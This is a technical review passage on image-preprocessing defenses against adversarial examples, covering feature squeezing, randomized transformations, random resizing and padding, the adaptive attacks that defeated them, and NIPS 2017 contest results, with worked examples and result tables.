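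#### A worked example with 4 bits

In a hypothetical calculation, an attacker raises a pixel's value by 8/255, or about 0.031. The filter's levels are 0.067 apart, and the cutoff between 0.400 and 0.467 is at 0.433.

- A pixel at 0.40 rises to 0.431, which is still below the cutoff. The filter returns 0.400, so the perturbation disappears.
- A pixel at 0.43 would round to 0.400 without the attack. It rises to 0.461 and now rounds to 0.467, so the filter has turned a change of 0.031 into a full step of 0.067.

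On the 0–255 scale, the levels are 17 apart and the attacker adds 8 to each pixel. If pixel values are evenly spread, 8 out of every 17 pixels (about 47%) cross a cutoff and jump by 17, and the rest don't change. The average change is 8/17 × 17 = 8, the same as before filtering.

The average matters if networks are nearly linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. In the earlier linear-score example, the expected rise after rounding to 4 bits is still 4.7. Rounding makes individual pixels change by too much or too little, but if these errors are independent, they mostly cancel and shift the total by only about 0.01.

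Rounding can still disturb an attack by concentrating its perturbation in fewer pixels. A shift of one level out of 255 moves about 6% of the pixels by 17 levels and leaves the rest unchanged, although the total change stays the same. This could break the finely tuned perturbations of iterative attacks more easily than those of FGSM.

#### Why digits are a special case

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) treats rounding as clustering, assigning each pixel value to the nearest level. If the values form tight clusters that lie far apart, a small change can't move a pixel from one cluster to another. If they don't, a few widely spaced levels destroy information that the classifier needs, while many closely spaced levels are easy for an attacker to cross.

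They measured how many different filtered images an attacker could reach from one original. For a typical MNIST image, the attacker could change the rounded value of only about 47 of the 784 pixels. They also tried CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, with a palette of 300 colours chosen to fit the data. The attacker could reach about 300^276 filtered images there, as many as if they could repaint 276 of the 1,024 pixels in any colour from the palette.

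Chen and colleagues then attacked the filter and classifier together, using a smooth approximation of the rounding step to compute gradients (a method called BPDA). On MNIST, rounding to two levels raised robust accuracy from 0% to 75.39% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 16 levels raised it only from 4.20% to 6.72%, even at the much smaller ε of 2/255, and clean accuracy fell from 95.01% to 92.71%. The 300-colour palette reached only 7.60% robust accuracy.

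Fashion-MNIST was much harder to protect than the MNIST digits, although its small grey pictures of clothes have the same format. With two colour levels, robust accuracy was 38.07% even at a smaller perturbation budget of 0.1, and clean accuracy dropped from 91.18% to 77.18%.

### Median filtering and non-local means

A median filter slides a small window across the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Photographers and engineers use it to remove "salt-and-pepper" noise (isolated black and white pixels) while keeping the edges of objects fairly sharp.

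Suppose a 3 × 3 window covers a smooth area where all nine pixels are about 0.50. If an attacker sets one pixel to 1.0, the median stays at about 0.50. The attacker has to change at least five of the nine pixels to control the output. But if the attacker raises all nine by 0.03, the median also rises by 0.03.

Xu and colleagues most often used a median filter with a 2 × 2 window. Four pixels have no single middle value, so they took the larger of the two middle values. Two bright pixels are therefore enough to make the output bright, even if the other two are dark.

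*Feature Squeezing* combines median filtering with rounding because the two counter different kinds of attack. An attack that limits L∞ makes small changes to many pixels, and rounding removes the many changes that are too small to cross a rounding cutoff. An attack that limits L0 changes few pixels but often moves them across most of the range from 0 to 1. Rounding leaves such a change almost intact, but a median filter discards it if the altered pixels are isolated.

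The third filter, non-local means, searches a larger area for similar patches and averages them. For a patch of brick wall, it might find other bricks several pixels away. Random noise differs between patches and tends to cancel in the average, while the shared pattern remains. Xu and colleagues describe each setting with three numbers, so 11-3-4 means an 11 × 11 search area, 3 × 3 patches and a filter strength of 4.

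### Results against static attacks

They tested the filters with eleven attacks, all designed against the classifier without the filters. For each dataset, they ran every attack on 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly. The classifier was a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy under some of these attacks, the average over all of them, and the clean accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner columns are for targeted attacks, where the target is the class numbered one above the true class.

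| Filter | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 | Average, all attacks | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| None | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 2.27% | 94.84% |
| 5-bit depth | 17% | 13% | 40% | 0% | 20.55% | 94.55% |
| 4-bit depth | 21% | 29% | 84% | 7% | 44.82% | 93.11% |
| 2 × 2 median | 38% | 56% | 87% | 88% | 77.27% | 89.29% |
| Non-local means (11-3-4) | 27% | 46% | 84% | 11% | 53.00% | 91.18% |
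| **ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| None | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 2.78% | 69.70% |
| 5-bit depth | 2% | 0% | 68% | 7% | 30.56% | 69.40% |
| 4-bit depth | 5% | 4% | 84% | 38% | 52.11% | 68.00% |
| 2 × 2 median | 22% | 28% | 81% | 85% | 68.11% | 65.40% |
| 3 × 3 median | 33% | 41% | 77% | 81% | 67.22% | 62.10% |
| Non-local means (11-3-4) | 10% | 25% | 87% | 43% | 57.11% | 65.40% |

Rounding did badly against L0 attacks, as expected, and the median did well. On MNIST, rounding to 1 bit raised accuracy against a Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack from 0% to 100%, but accuracy against the L0 version stayed at 0%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, however, the 2 × 2 median beat 4-bit rounding against ten of the eleven attacks, including the L∞ attacks that rounding was supposed to handle.

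The averages make the filters look stronger than they are. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of Carlini-Wagner, and an attacker would choose whichever attack works best. Against the 2 × 2 median filter, the most effective was FGSM, which left 38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 22% on ImageNet. The perturbation budgets were also small. FGSM changed each intensity by about 4 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet, and iterative FGSM by about half as much.

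Xu and colleagues were surprised that the simplest attacks were the hardest to counter. They suspected that FGSM and its iterative form make larger perturbations than Carlini-Wagner, while the team's filters are best at removing small ones. In a short companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), the same three researchers observe that an attack that changes the image as little as possible is also easier to filter out. Kurakin and colleagues had found the same pattern with printed photographs, where FGSM examples survived best.

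The benefit also varies with the network. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) applied 4-bit rounding to static FGSM examples at the smallest budget they tried. The rounding had a destruction rate of 52.23% on ResNet50, a standard large network, but only 16.30% on MobileNetV2. They write that nobody had tested such filters on MobileNet-type networks, although the ImageNet results in *Feature Squeezing* come from a network of that type.

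On clean CIFAR-10 images, median filtering lowered the DenseNet's accuracy by 5.55 percentage points, more than three times as much as 4-bit rounding did. The loss of accuracy can be larger in other tasks. In *VisualJevBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision models whose outputs include boxes around objects, median filtering intercepted more attacks than any other defense tested. But no defense intercepted more than 28%, and median filtering turned 13.89% of the correct box decisions into wrong ones.

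### The detector, and a warning about single filters

The detector computes a score for each image x,

score(x) = max over filters g of ‖f(x) − f(g(x))‖₁

where f gives the list of class probabilities and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The score is 0 if filtering changes nothing and 2 if the classifier moves all its confidence from one class to another. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used for calibration exceeded it. This needs no adversarial examples and no retraining. With 1-bit rounding and a 2 × 2 median, the detector caught 98.15% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST. With 5-bit rounding, a 2 × 2 median and non-local means, it caught 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet. On new clean images it raised false alarms for 3.98%, 4.93% and 8.33% respectively. FGSM was again the weak point, with only 20.8% of successful examples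 caught on CIFAR-10 and 43.4% on ImageNet.

Xu and colleagues wrote that they did not propose a single squeezer as a defense, because an attacker could exploit it. Their example is an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. People see a plain grey square, but the 1-bit filter turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker encoded in the pixels. The detector would flag this image, since the classifier gives very different outputs for the grey square and the picture.

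Researchers still use the detector for comparison. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for instance, includes a version with only a 2 × 2 median filter among its baselines.

### The reply of June 2017

Two months after the first version of *Feature Squeezing* appeared, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) reported in *Adversarial Example Defenses* that they had broken both the individual filters and the detector. Their broader question was whether several weak defenses can be combined into a strong one. Feature squeezing was a good test because each filter was meant to stop attacks that the others missed.

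They started from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and adapted it to each part of the defense:

- **Rounding.** Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so they ran the optimizer on the classifier without the filter. After every step they rounded the current image and checked whether the classifier got it wrong. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the smallest perturbation that worked.
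- **Median filter.** They wrote a version that passes gradients and attacked filter and classifier as one network, as Gu and Rigazio had done with their autoencoder in 2014.
- **Detector.** They optimized against the unfiltered and smoothed images at the same time, and kept only results that fooled the classifier and scored below 0.3076, the threshold of the original MNIST detector.

These attacks succeeded on every image in all the recommended configurations they tested. The defenses therefore differ only in how large a perturbation they force on the attacker. The table gives the average L2 distortion:

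| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median (3 × 3 on MNIST, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 intensity values, so an L2 distortion of 0.945 is a root-mean-square change of about 4 levels out of 255, compared with about 1 level without a defense. Rounding to 3 bits therefore more than quadrupled the distortion an attacker needed, but the perturbation was still invisible.

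The median filter had looked like the best of the three against static attacks, but it gave no protection against this one. On MNIST, a larger window even helped the attacker. With a 5 × 5 median, the average distortion fell to 0.612, less than half of what was needed to fool the undefended classifier. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder had also reduced the distortion an attacker needed.

On CIFAR-10, fooling the detector took less distortion than fooling rounding alone, which is odd. An image that passes the detector must fool the classifier and get nearly the same output after rounding, so it will usually fool the rounded classifier too. The figure of 0.945 for rounding alone is therefore probably too high, and a better search would have beaten 3-bit rounding with smaller changes. He et al. also found that their adversarial images scored as less suspicious on the detector than clean ones, averaging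 0.168 against 0.225.

Their results on MNIST are less convincing. A distortion of 4.76, which they call very small, is a root-mean-square change of 0.17 across 784 pixels, or about 43 levels out of 255. People can easily see a change of that size, even if they can still read most of the digits.

### Turning up ordinary attacks

An attacker may not even need to know about the detector. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, left the attacks as they were and changed only their settings. In the Carlini-Wagner attack they raised κ, which sets how far the image has to go into the wrong class, step by step from the value of 10 that Xu and colleagues had used. They measured how often the untargeted attack both fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier and escaped the detector:

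| κ | Success rate | Average L2 distortion | Average largest change to an intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.274 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.712 | 0.073 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.416 | 0.130 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.827 | 0.243 |

The detector relies on the filter changing the classifier's answer. If an image lies deep inside the wrong class, the classifier gives the same wrong answer with and without the filter, and the score stays low.

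Iterative FGSM evaded the CIFAR-10 detector every time once its budget reached about 0.07, or 18 intensity levels. On MNIST it needed nearly the full range of intensities, which visibly distorted the digits. EAD, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack, did better on MNIST, succeeding on 95% of the digits at κ = 30. It also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes, which favours perturbations concentrated in fewer pixels.

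Eighteen levels is more than twice the usual budget of 8, but a later comparison of eight detectors, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), suggests that 8 is enough to evade feature squeezing on CIFAR-10. With its threshold set to flag about 5% of clean images, feature squeezing caught 8.2% of successful PGD examples at ε = 8/255, hardly better than chance, and 0.2% at 16/255, which is worse than chance. The attacks were also static, meaning they were not designed to evade the detector. On MNIST, feature squeezing still caught 94.61% on average, so the earlier good results held up on digits but not on photographs.

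### How Xu and colleagues answered

The conference version of *Feature Squeezing*, from February 2018, discusses adaptive attackers. Xu and colleagues ran the attack by He and colleagues on their own MNIST classifier and a stricter detector, whose threshold was 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images instead of 100%. Targeted attacks succeeded on 44% when they aimed at the next class and on 24% when they aimed at the least likely class.

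They objected that even these figures exaggerate the threat, because the attack could change pixels by any amount and many of the resulting images were unrecognizable. Across successful untargeted examples, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79 of the full range. When they clipped every change to 0.3, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of images and the targeted attacks on none.

The complaint about unlimited perturbations is fair for MNIST, but clipping a finished perturbation is a poor way to test an attack under a limit. The attack minimized L2 distortion, which allows large changes to a few pixels. The optimizer chose the changes to work together, so shrinking the large ones afterwards destroys the perturbation. An attacker limited to 0.3 would search within that limit from the start. Xu and colleagues also ran this test only on MNIST, the dataset that suits their filters best,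 because they had no version of non-local means that worked with the attack code.

They suggested randomness as a countermeasure and drew the 1-bit filter's cutoff from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. With no limit on the perturbation, the success rate of the untargeted attack fell from 68% to 17.0%. When the attacker prepared for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, the success rate rose again to 46.5%, but the images became even more distorted. Averaging over a defender's possible random choices later became a standard way to attack randomized filters.

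Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, ran the missing adaptive test on colour images. They added a penalty for the detector's score to the attacker's loss, used smooth approximations for the filters without useful gradients, and searched within an L∞ budget of 0.1 (about 26 levels) from the start. With the detector set to reject 10% of clean images, it caught 89.2% of static adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 73.7% on ImageNet. Against the adaptive attacks it caught at most 2.1% and 0.2%, even though a budget of 0.1 often leaves visible traces.

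## Late 2017: random and non-differentiable transformations

Attacks that He and colleagues designed for median filtering and bit-depth reduction had broken both. In late 2017 two teams proposed filters meant to resist attackers who know about them. Guo and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and Cornell University, rebuilt each image in ways that are random and hard to differentiate. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) relies on randomness alone. Its filter enlarges the image by a small random amount and adds a border of zeros of random width on each side.

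### What makes a filter hard to attack

Guo and colleagues argued that a filter's strength depends on whether an attacker can include it in the attack. They expected median filtering to be weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it. They concluded that a strong filter should be non-differentiable and random.

If the filter is not differentiable, the attacker can't backpropagate the classifier's gradient through it to the original pixels. If the filter is random, the attacker can compute a gradient for one draw, but the defender will classify the image after a different draw. The attacker then has to find a single perturbation that works across the range of filtered images the defender might produce.

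The random draw can also serve as the secret key that Kerckhoffs' principle allows. But Guo and colleagues' rule is about how easily an attacker can *find* adversarial examples, so a filter could fully satisfy it and still leave adversarial examples within the perturbation budget around almost every image.

### Total-variation minimization

The total variation of an image is how much neighbouring pixels differ, added up over the whole image. It is zero for a flat grey square and high for fine noise. Engineers had used it to remove noise since 1992. Guo and colleagues combined it with randomly discarding half of the image's pixels.

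For every colour value x(i,j,k), at row i, column j and colour channel k, the filter draws a mask value m(i,j,k) that is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It keeps the values with m = 1 and ignores the rest. It then looks for the image z that minimizes

Σ m(i,j,k) · [z(i,j,k) − x(i,j,k)]² + 0.03 · TV(z)

The first term is the squared error on the kept values, and the second penalizes variation anywhere in the new image. The first term omits the discarded values, so the minimization fills them in from their surroundings. To compute TV(z), the filter takes the differences between adjacent rows of pixels and between adjacent columns, separately for each colour, and adds up their Euclidean lengths.

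(Guo and colleagues' notation is inconsistent. Their text keeps the pixels where the mask is 1, but their formula gives those pixels a weight of zero. It also leaves the error term unsquared, whereas the usual form of total-variation denoising squares it.)

The quantity to minimize is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Differentiating the result is harder, because an attacker would need to know how the solution for the entire image shifts when one input value changes, and that depends on which values the filter happened to keep.

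#### A worked example

For example, eight grey pixels in a row might all have the value 0.50. An attacker raises the fourth by 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, and the filter happens to keep pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked row | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kept values | – | 0.50 | – | 0.53 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | – |
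| Rebuilt row | 0.5075 | 0.5075 | 0.5075 | 0.5075 | 0.5075 | 0.5075 | 0.5075 | 0.5075 |

In a single row, the total variation is the sum of the absolute steps from pixel to pixel. Reproducing the spike gives no error, but the steps up and down of 0.03 each add a penalty of 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0018. A flat row at 0.5075, the average of the kept values, has no variation and a squared error of only about 0.0007. No other row has a lower total of error and penalty, so the filter returns the flat one, replacing the spike with a uniform rise of about two levels out of 255. In half of all draws, the filter discards pixel 4 and returns a row at exactly 0.50.

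The filter preserves real edges because flattening them would add a larger penalty than keeping them. Suppose the left four pixels in a row are 0.20, the right four are 0.80, and the filter keeps two on each side. Flattening the row to 0.50 would give a penalty of 0.36, while keeping the edge unchanged gives 0.018. The best solution is 0.2075 on the left and 0.7925 on the right, so the edge loses little contrast.

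However, if the attacker raises all eight pixels by 0.03, the total variation doesn't change and the filter passes the whole perturbation through. Guo and colleagues expected the filter to work because adversarial perturbations "tend to be small and localized". FGSM perturbations are small, but they change nearly every pixel.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, the filter removed nearly all of an iterative FGSM perturbation from the smooth background, but it also altered edges and textures. They expected these alterations to do little harm because no attacker had designed them. Dziugaite and colleagues' 2016 shuffled-noise test gives reason to doubt this, since a change that no attacker had designed lowered accuracy.

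### Image quilting

Quilting comes from computer graphics, where Efros and Freeman introduced it in 2001 to synthesize textures. Guo and colleagues used it to replace every part of the attacked image with a similar piece of a clean one:

1. They cut a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels at random from the ImageNet training photographs.
2. For each position on a grid over the input image, the filter finds the K patches in this collection whose pixel values are closest to the image there.
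3. It picks one of the K at random and places it in the new image.
4. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the filter cuts each overlap along the line where the join is least visible.

The new image contains only pixels from clean photographs, so none of the attacker's pixel values reach the classifier. But the attacker still has some influence, because the filter uses the attacked image to choose the patches. A perturbation can change which patches the filter chooses, and the classifier could in principle misclassify the resulting image even though every patch is clean.

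This influence is hard to exploit with gradients. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the choice of patch unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Otherwise, the change causes an abrupt switch to a different patch. The cutting step adds more discontinuities.

Quilting creates difficulties for the defender too. A 5 × 5 colour patch has 75 values, and even a million patches can't match every patch of a photograph closely, so quilted images look coarse. In the documentation for their code, Guo and colleagues explain that quilting takes too much computation to run during training, so they transformed the training images in advance.

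### Averaging over random crops

Guo and colleagues' cropping defense cuts 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels from each 224 × 224 image, enlarges each square to 224 × 224, and averages the classifier's predictions. Each crop covers about 16% of the image and can be in any of 18,225 positions. As in Luo and colleagues' work on foveation, cropping and enlarging change the perturbation's position and scale from those for which the attacker computed it.

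Cropping meets only half of the design rule because, although it is random, an attacker can easily differentiate through the cutting and enlarging for any given crop.

### Three tests on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues tested these three filters together with 3-bit rounding and JPEG at quality 75. Their standard classifier was a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy on clean images. They attacked it with FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and measured attack strength as the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image. On this scale, their iterative FGSM example with a budget of 0.03 per intensity came to 0.075. They also scaled up the Carlini-Wagner perturbations by a constant, so those images did not all lie just across a decision boundary.

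#### Filtering only at test time

In this gray-box test, the attacker had the weights of the ResNet-50 and attacked it directly, and the defender filtered the resulting images. Without a filter, FGSM succeeded on 80–90% of the images and the other attacks on nearly all. The network classified 40–60% of the adversarial images correctly with averaging over crops, and 30–40% with total-variation minimization or quilting.

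Accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, but quilting severely reduced accuracy on clean images. Guo and colleagues suspected that cropping did best partly because ordinary training already includes random crops, while the network had not been trained on quilted or smoothed photographs.

#### Retrained networks and a black-box attacker

To remove this disadvantage, they trained new ResNet-50 networks on filtered images and tested them on the same adversarial images. The attacker had computed those images for the original network, without access to the new weights or the filter. Every filter did much better than in the test without retraining. Quilting stopped 80–90% of the attacks, even those with a relative perturbation size close to 0.08.

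Combining filters and changing the classifier's architecture helped a little more. The best system used an Inception-v4 network and averaged its predictions over crops, total-variation minimization and quilting. It had 75.1% accuracy on clean images and 70.4–71.5% under the four attacks, at a relative perturbation size of 0.06. Some of this resistance must come from changing the network, because perturbations made for a ResNet-50 do not always fool an Inception-v4. The comparison includes no unfiltered Inception-v4, so it doesn't show how much the filters contributed.

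#### Retrained networks and a gray-box attacker

In the hardest test, Guo and colleagues attacked the retrained networks directly. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG gave weak protection, but with the other three filters the networks classified up to about half of the adversarial images correctly. The table gives the accuracy at a relative perturbation size of 0.06. For comparison, its last column shows a network with ensemble adversarial training, which uses FGSM examples made for the network itself and for another network.

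| Attack | Crops | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

Guo and colleagues reported that their filters were 18 to 24 times as robust as adversarial training against DeepFool. This comparison favours the filters because the attacks on them targeted only the classifier, not the transformation in front of it. The adversarially trained network has no filter, so the attacks on it targeted the entire defended system.

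Guo and colleagues called this test "white-box" in an early version of the paper and described an attacker who knows the filter, but the attacks did not use that knowledge. In the abstract of the published April 2018 version, they instead claim that their best defense stops 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box ones.

A ResNet-50 trained on quilted images classified 64.1% of Carlini-Wagner images correctly when the attacker had used the original network, and 30.5% when the attacker had the retrained weights. The filter and the perturbation size were the same in both tests, and neither attack targeted the filter. More than half of the apparent robustness therefore depended on the attacker not having the retrained network.

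#### Did randomness make the difference?

Guo and colleagues concluded from the last test that randomness is "particularly crucial", since the three random filters did better than rounding and JPEG. But randomness is meant to stop an attacker who takes the filter into account, and none of these attackers did. The random filters also change an image far more than 3-bit rounding or JPEG at quality 75, so their advantage may come from the size of those changes.

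The black-box test supports this alternative. In that test, and in the one without retraining, Guo and colleagues set K to 1, so quilting always took the closest patch and made no random choice. This deterministic version stopped 80–90% of the attacks.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues wanted a defense that barely affects clean images and needs no retraining. Their classifiers took 299 × 299 pixel images. Their filter picks a random whole number r from 299 to 330, resizes the image to r × r, and pads it with zeros to 331 × 331. The resized image can be anywhere in the padded frame.

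An image of size r fits in 332 − r positions horizontally and as many vertically. The total number of patterns is therefore

33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528

where the first square counts the positions for r = 299 and the last those for r = 330. The patterns are not equally likely if the filter draws every size with the same probability. The four largest sizes have only 54 patterns between them, but they would come up in one draw out of eight.

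Xie and colleagues expected the filter to work best against iterative attacks, whose perturbations depend closely on the details of one network. Kurakin and colleagues had given a similar explanation for the fragility of iterative perturbations after their camera test. In slides also titled *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Wang and colleagues add that training on a large dataset makes a network fairly tolerant of changes in scale and padding, so the filter should reduce accuracy on clean images very little.

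#### Attackers with more and more knowledge

They tested the filter on 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly, so clean accuracy without the filter was 100%. The filter lowered this to 97.3% for Inception-v3 and to between 98.3% and 99.3% for three other networks.

Xie and colleagues then compared three attackers. The first ignored the filter and attacked the bare classifier. The second attacked the classifier with one fixed pattern in front of it, which kept the image at its original size and added 16 zeros on every side. The third and most thorough looked for a perturbation that works for 21 fixed patterns at once, combining five sizes with placements in the corners and the centre. They tested this last attack on only 500 images because it took so much computation. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3, with ε on the 0–255 scale.

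| Attack | No filter | Filter, attacker ignores it | Filter, attack on 1 pattern | Filter, attack on 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 31.1% | 54.5% | 53.9% | 34.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

When the attacker did not account for the filter, it undid nearly every DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner example. It helped much less against FGSM, especially as ε grew, a weakness earlier filters shared. To compensate, Xie and colleagues put their filter in front of a network with ensemble adversarial training, which resists one-step attacks well. The combination was 94.3% accurate against FGSM at ε = 10 and 98.8% accurate against Carlini-Wagner.

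Knowing one pattern hardly helped the attacker, but knowing 21 helped a great deal. Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner fell from 97.4% to 62.9%. Under FGSM at ε = 10 it fell to 32.8%, about the same as Inception-v3 without a filter. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under Carlini-Wagner fell less, from 99.1% to 86.1%.

The filter could produce only 20 of the attacker's 21 patterns, because it never enlarges an image to the full 331 pixels. The attacker therefore undid much of the protection by preparing for less than 0.2% of the possible patterns, which suggests that a perturbation that works for a varied sample of patterns tends to work for others too.

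Xie and colleagues recognized that the strongest attacker would prepare for all 12,528 patterns, but dismissed this as "computationally impossible", writing that fooling so many patterns at once would take extremely long and might never converge. But an attacker can estimate the average gradient from a few random patterns at each step. Each estimate is noisy, but drawing new patterns at every step lets the errors cancel over time.

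#### How little it takes to break a perturbation

Xie and colleagues also tested padding with almost no randomness. They enlarged the images to 330 × 330, so that padding to 331 × 331 left only four possible positions, each one pixel away from its neighbours. The attacker prepared for three of the positions and the defender used the fourth. Inception-v3 still correctly classified 97.2% of DeepFool images and 70.2% of Carlini-Wagner images, but only 38.8% of FGSM images at ε = 10. Resizing by one pixel, from 330 to 331, was more effective, with accuracies of 99.4% for DeepFool, 97.8% for Carlini-Wagner and 51.0% for FGSM.

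Random brightness changes of up to 32 levels out of 255 also restored 79.4% of the DeepFool images, but they had no measurable effect against FGSM at ε = 10.

A filter's success against an attack is weak evidence that the filter is a good defense if a one-pixel shift or a change in brightness can also undo that attack. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner keep their perturbations small, so the results for FGSM, which always uses its whole perturbation budget, are more informative.

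### The NIPS 2017 contest

Xie and colleagues also entered their filter in a public contest where other teams wrote the attacks. Google Brain organized the contest for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results.

Teams could submit attacks, defenses or both. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses, which the organizers ran against each other on 5,000 secret images. For each batch of 100 images, they randomly chose an L∞ perturbation limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255, and each program had 500 seconds per batch. The attackers could not query or inspect the defenses. A defense's score was essentially its accuracy averaged over all the attacks.

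Xie and colleagues submitted their filter with a publicly available network trained using ensemble adversarial training. They narrowed the range of sizes to 310–330, flipped the image left to right half the time, and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. Their entry came second among the 107 defenses, behind a trained denoising network.

| Rank | Defense | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
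|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained denoising network | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, adversarially trained network | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 2 × 2 median filter, several adversarially trained networks | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Entry with the best worst-case result | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Adversarially trained network without a filter | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The network in 56th place is the one Xie and colleagues used, so the random filter and the averaging raised its score by 15 percentage points. According to their slides, almost all the top attack teams had included this public network among their targets, which helps explain the size of the gain. The attacks were closely tailored to the network without the filter, so they worked less well when the filter was added.

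The setting for Xie and colleagues' entry was gray-box at most, because the attackers did not know about the resizing and padding. Xie and colleagues described the entry as defending against white-box attacks because the attackers had the network.

The averages also include many weak attacks. The organizers' baseline FGSM attack fooled the defenses 34.6% of the time, while the best attack fooled them 78.2% of the time. A real attacker would choose the attack that works best against the defense. The worst-case column is closer to that situation, and in it the second-placed defense classified only a quarter of the images correctly. Kurakin and colleagues still considered the results a sign that practical systems could achieve reasonable robustness in black-box settings.

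#### A median filter in fourth place

Yerkebulan Berdibekov's entry placed a 2 × 2 median filter in front of several adversarially trained networks. His experiments used a perturbation budget of 16 levels. Perturbations made for the same networks without the filter fooled an ensemble of four of them 100% of the time, and the filter reduced this to 39.4%. Perturbations made for seven ordinary networks fooled the ensemble 28.8% of the time, and the filter raised this to 35.0%. The filter made little difference to any of the attacks when placed in front of an ordinary Inception-v4.

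Berdibekov's results fit the view that median filtering mainly disrupts perturbations tuned to one exact set of weights. He speculated that the filter was not really cleaning the images. He also reported that some contest attackers had begun smoothing their perturbations, and that the resulting images fooled smoothing defenses up to 50–60% of the time.

#### An attack that averaged over transformations

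Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, used a method that directly threatened random filters. At each step, Huang's untargeted attack distorted the image in several random ways, such as small rotations and changes of scale or perspective. It computed the gradient for each distorted version and moved along the average gradient.

Huang wanted perturbations that would work on unknown networks. With a budget of 16 levels, they fooled two adversarially trained networks that were not used in the attack 58% and 63% of the time. The same averaging can also estimate the gradient of a classifier behind a random filter, without covering every pattern the filter can produce. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0% against both random resizing and Guo and colleagues' strongest defense. Where the filter had no derivatives, they used a substitute.

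## 2017 and 2018: attacks that take the filter into account

Xie and colleagues had argued that attacking all 12,528 of their resizing and padding patterns was computationally impossible. The method that made such an attack practical came out of a separate dispute about whether adversarial examples can fool a moving camera.

### Stop signs seen from a car

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that a moving camera already acts as a filter. As a car approaches a stop sign, the distance and angle change from frame to frame, so a perturbation computed for one view should fail in most of the others.

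They made adversarial versions of 100 photographs of stop signs for YOLO, a network that finds and labels the objects in a scene. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The perturbations were large by the standards of the field, with FGSM changing each intensity by 51 levels out of 255. L-BFGS in the table is the optimization attack that Szegedy and colleagues had used. These were the destruction rates:

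| Attack on the detector | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative FGSM | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |

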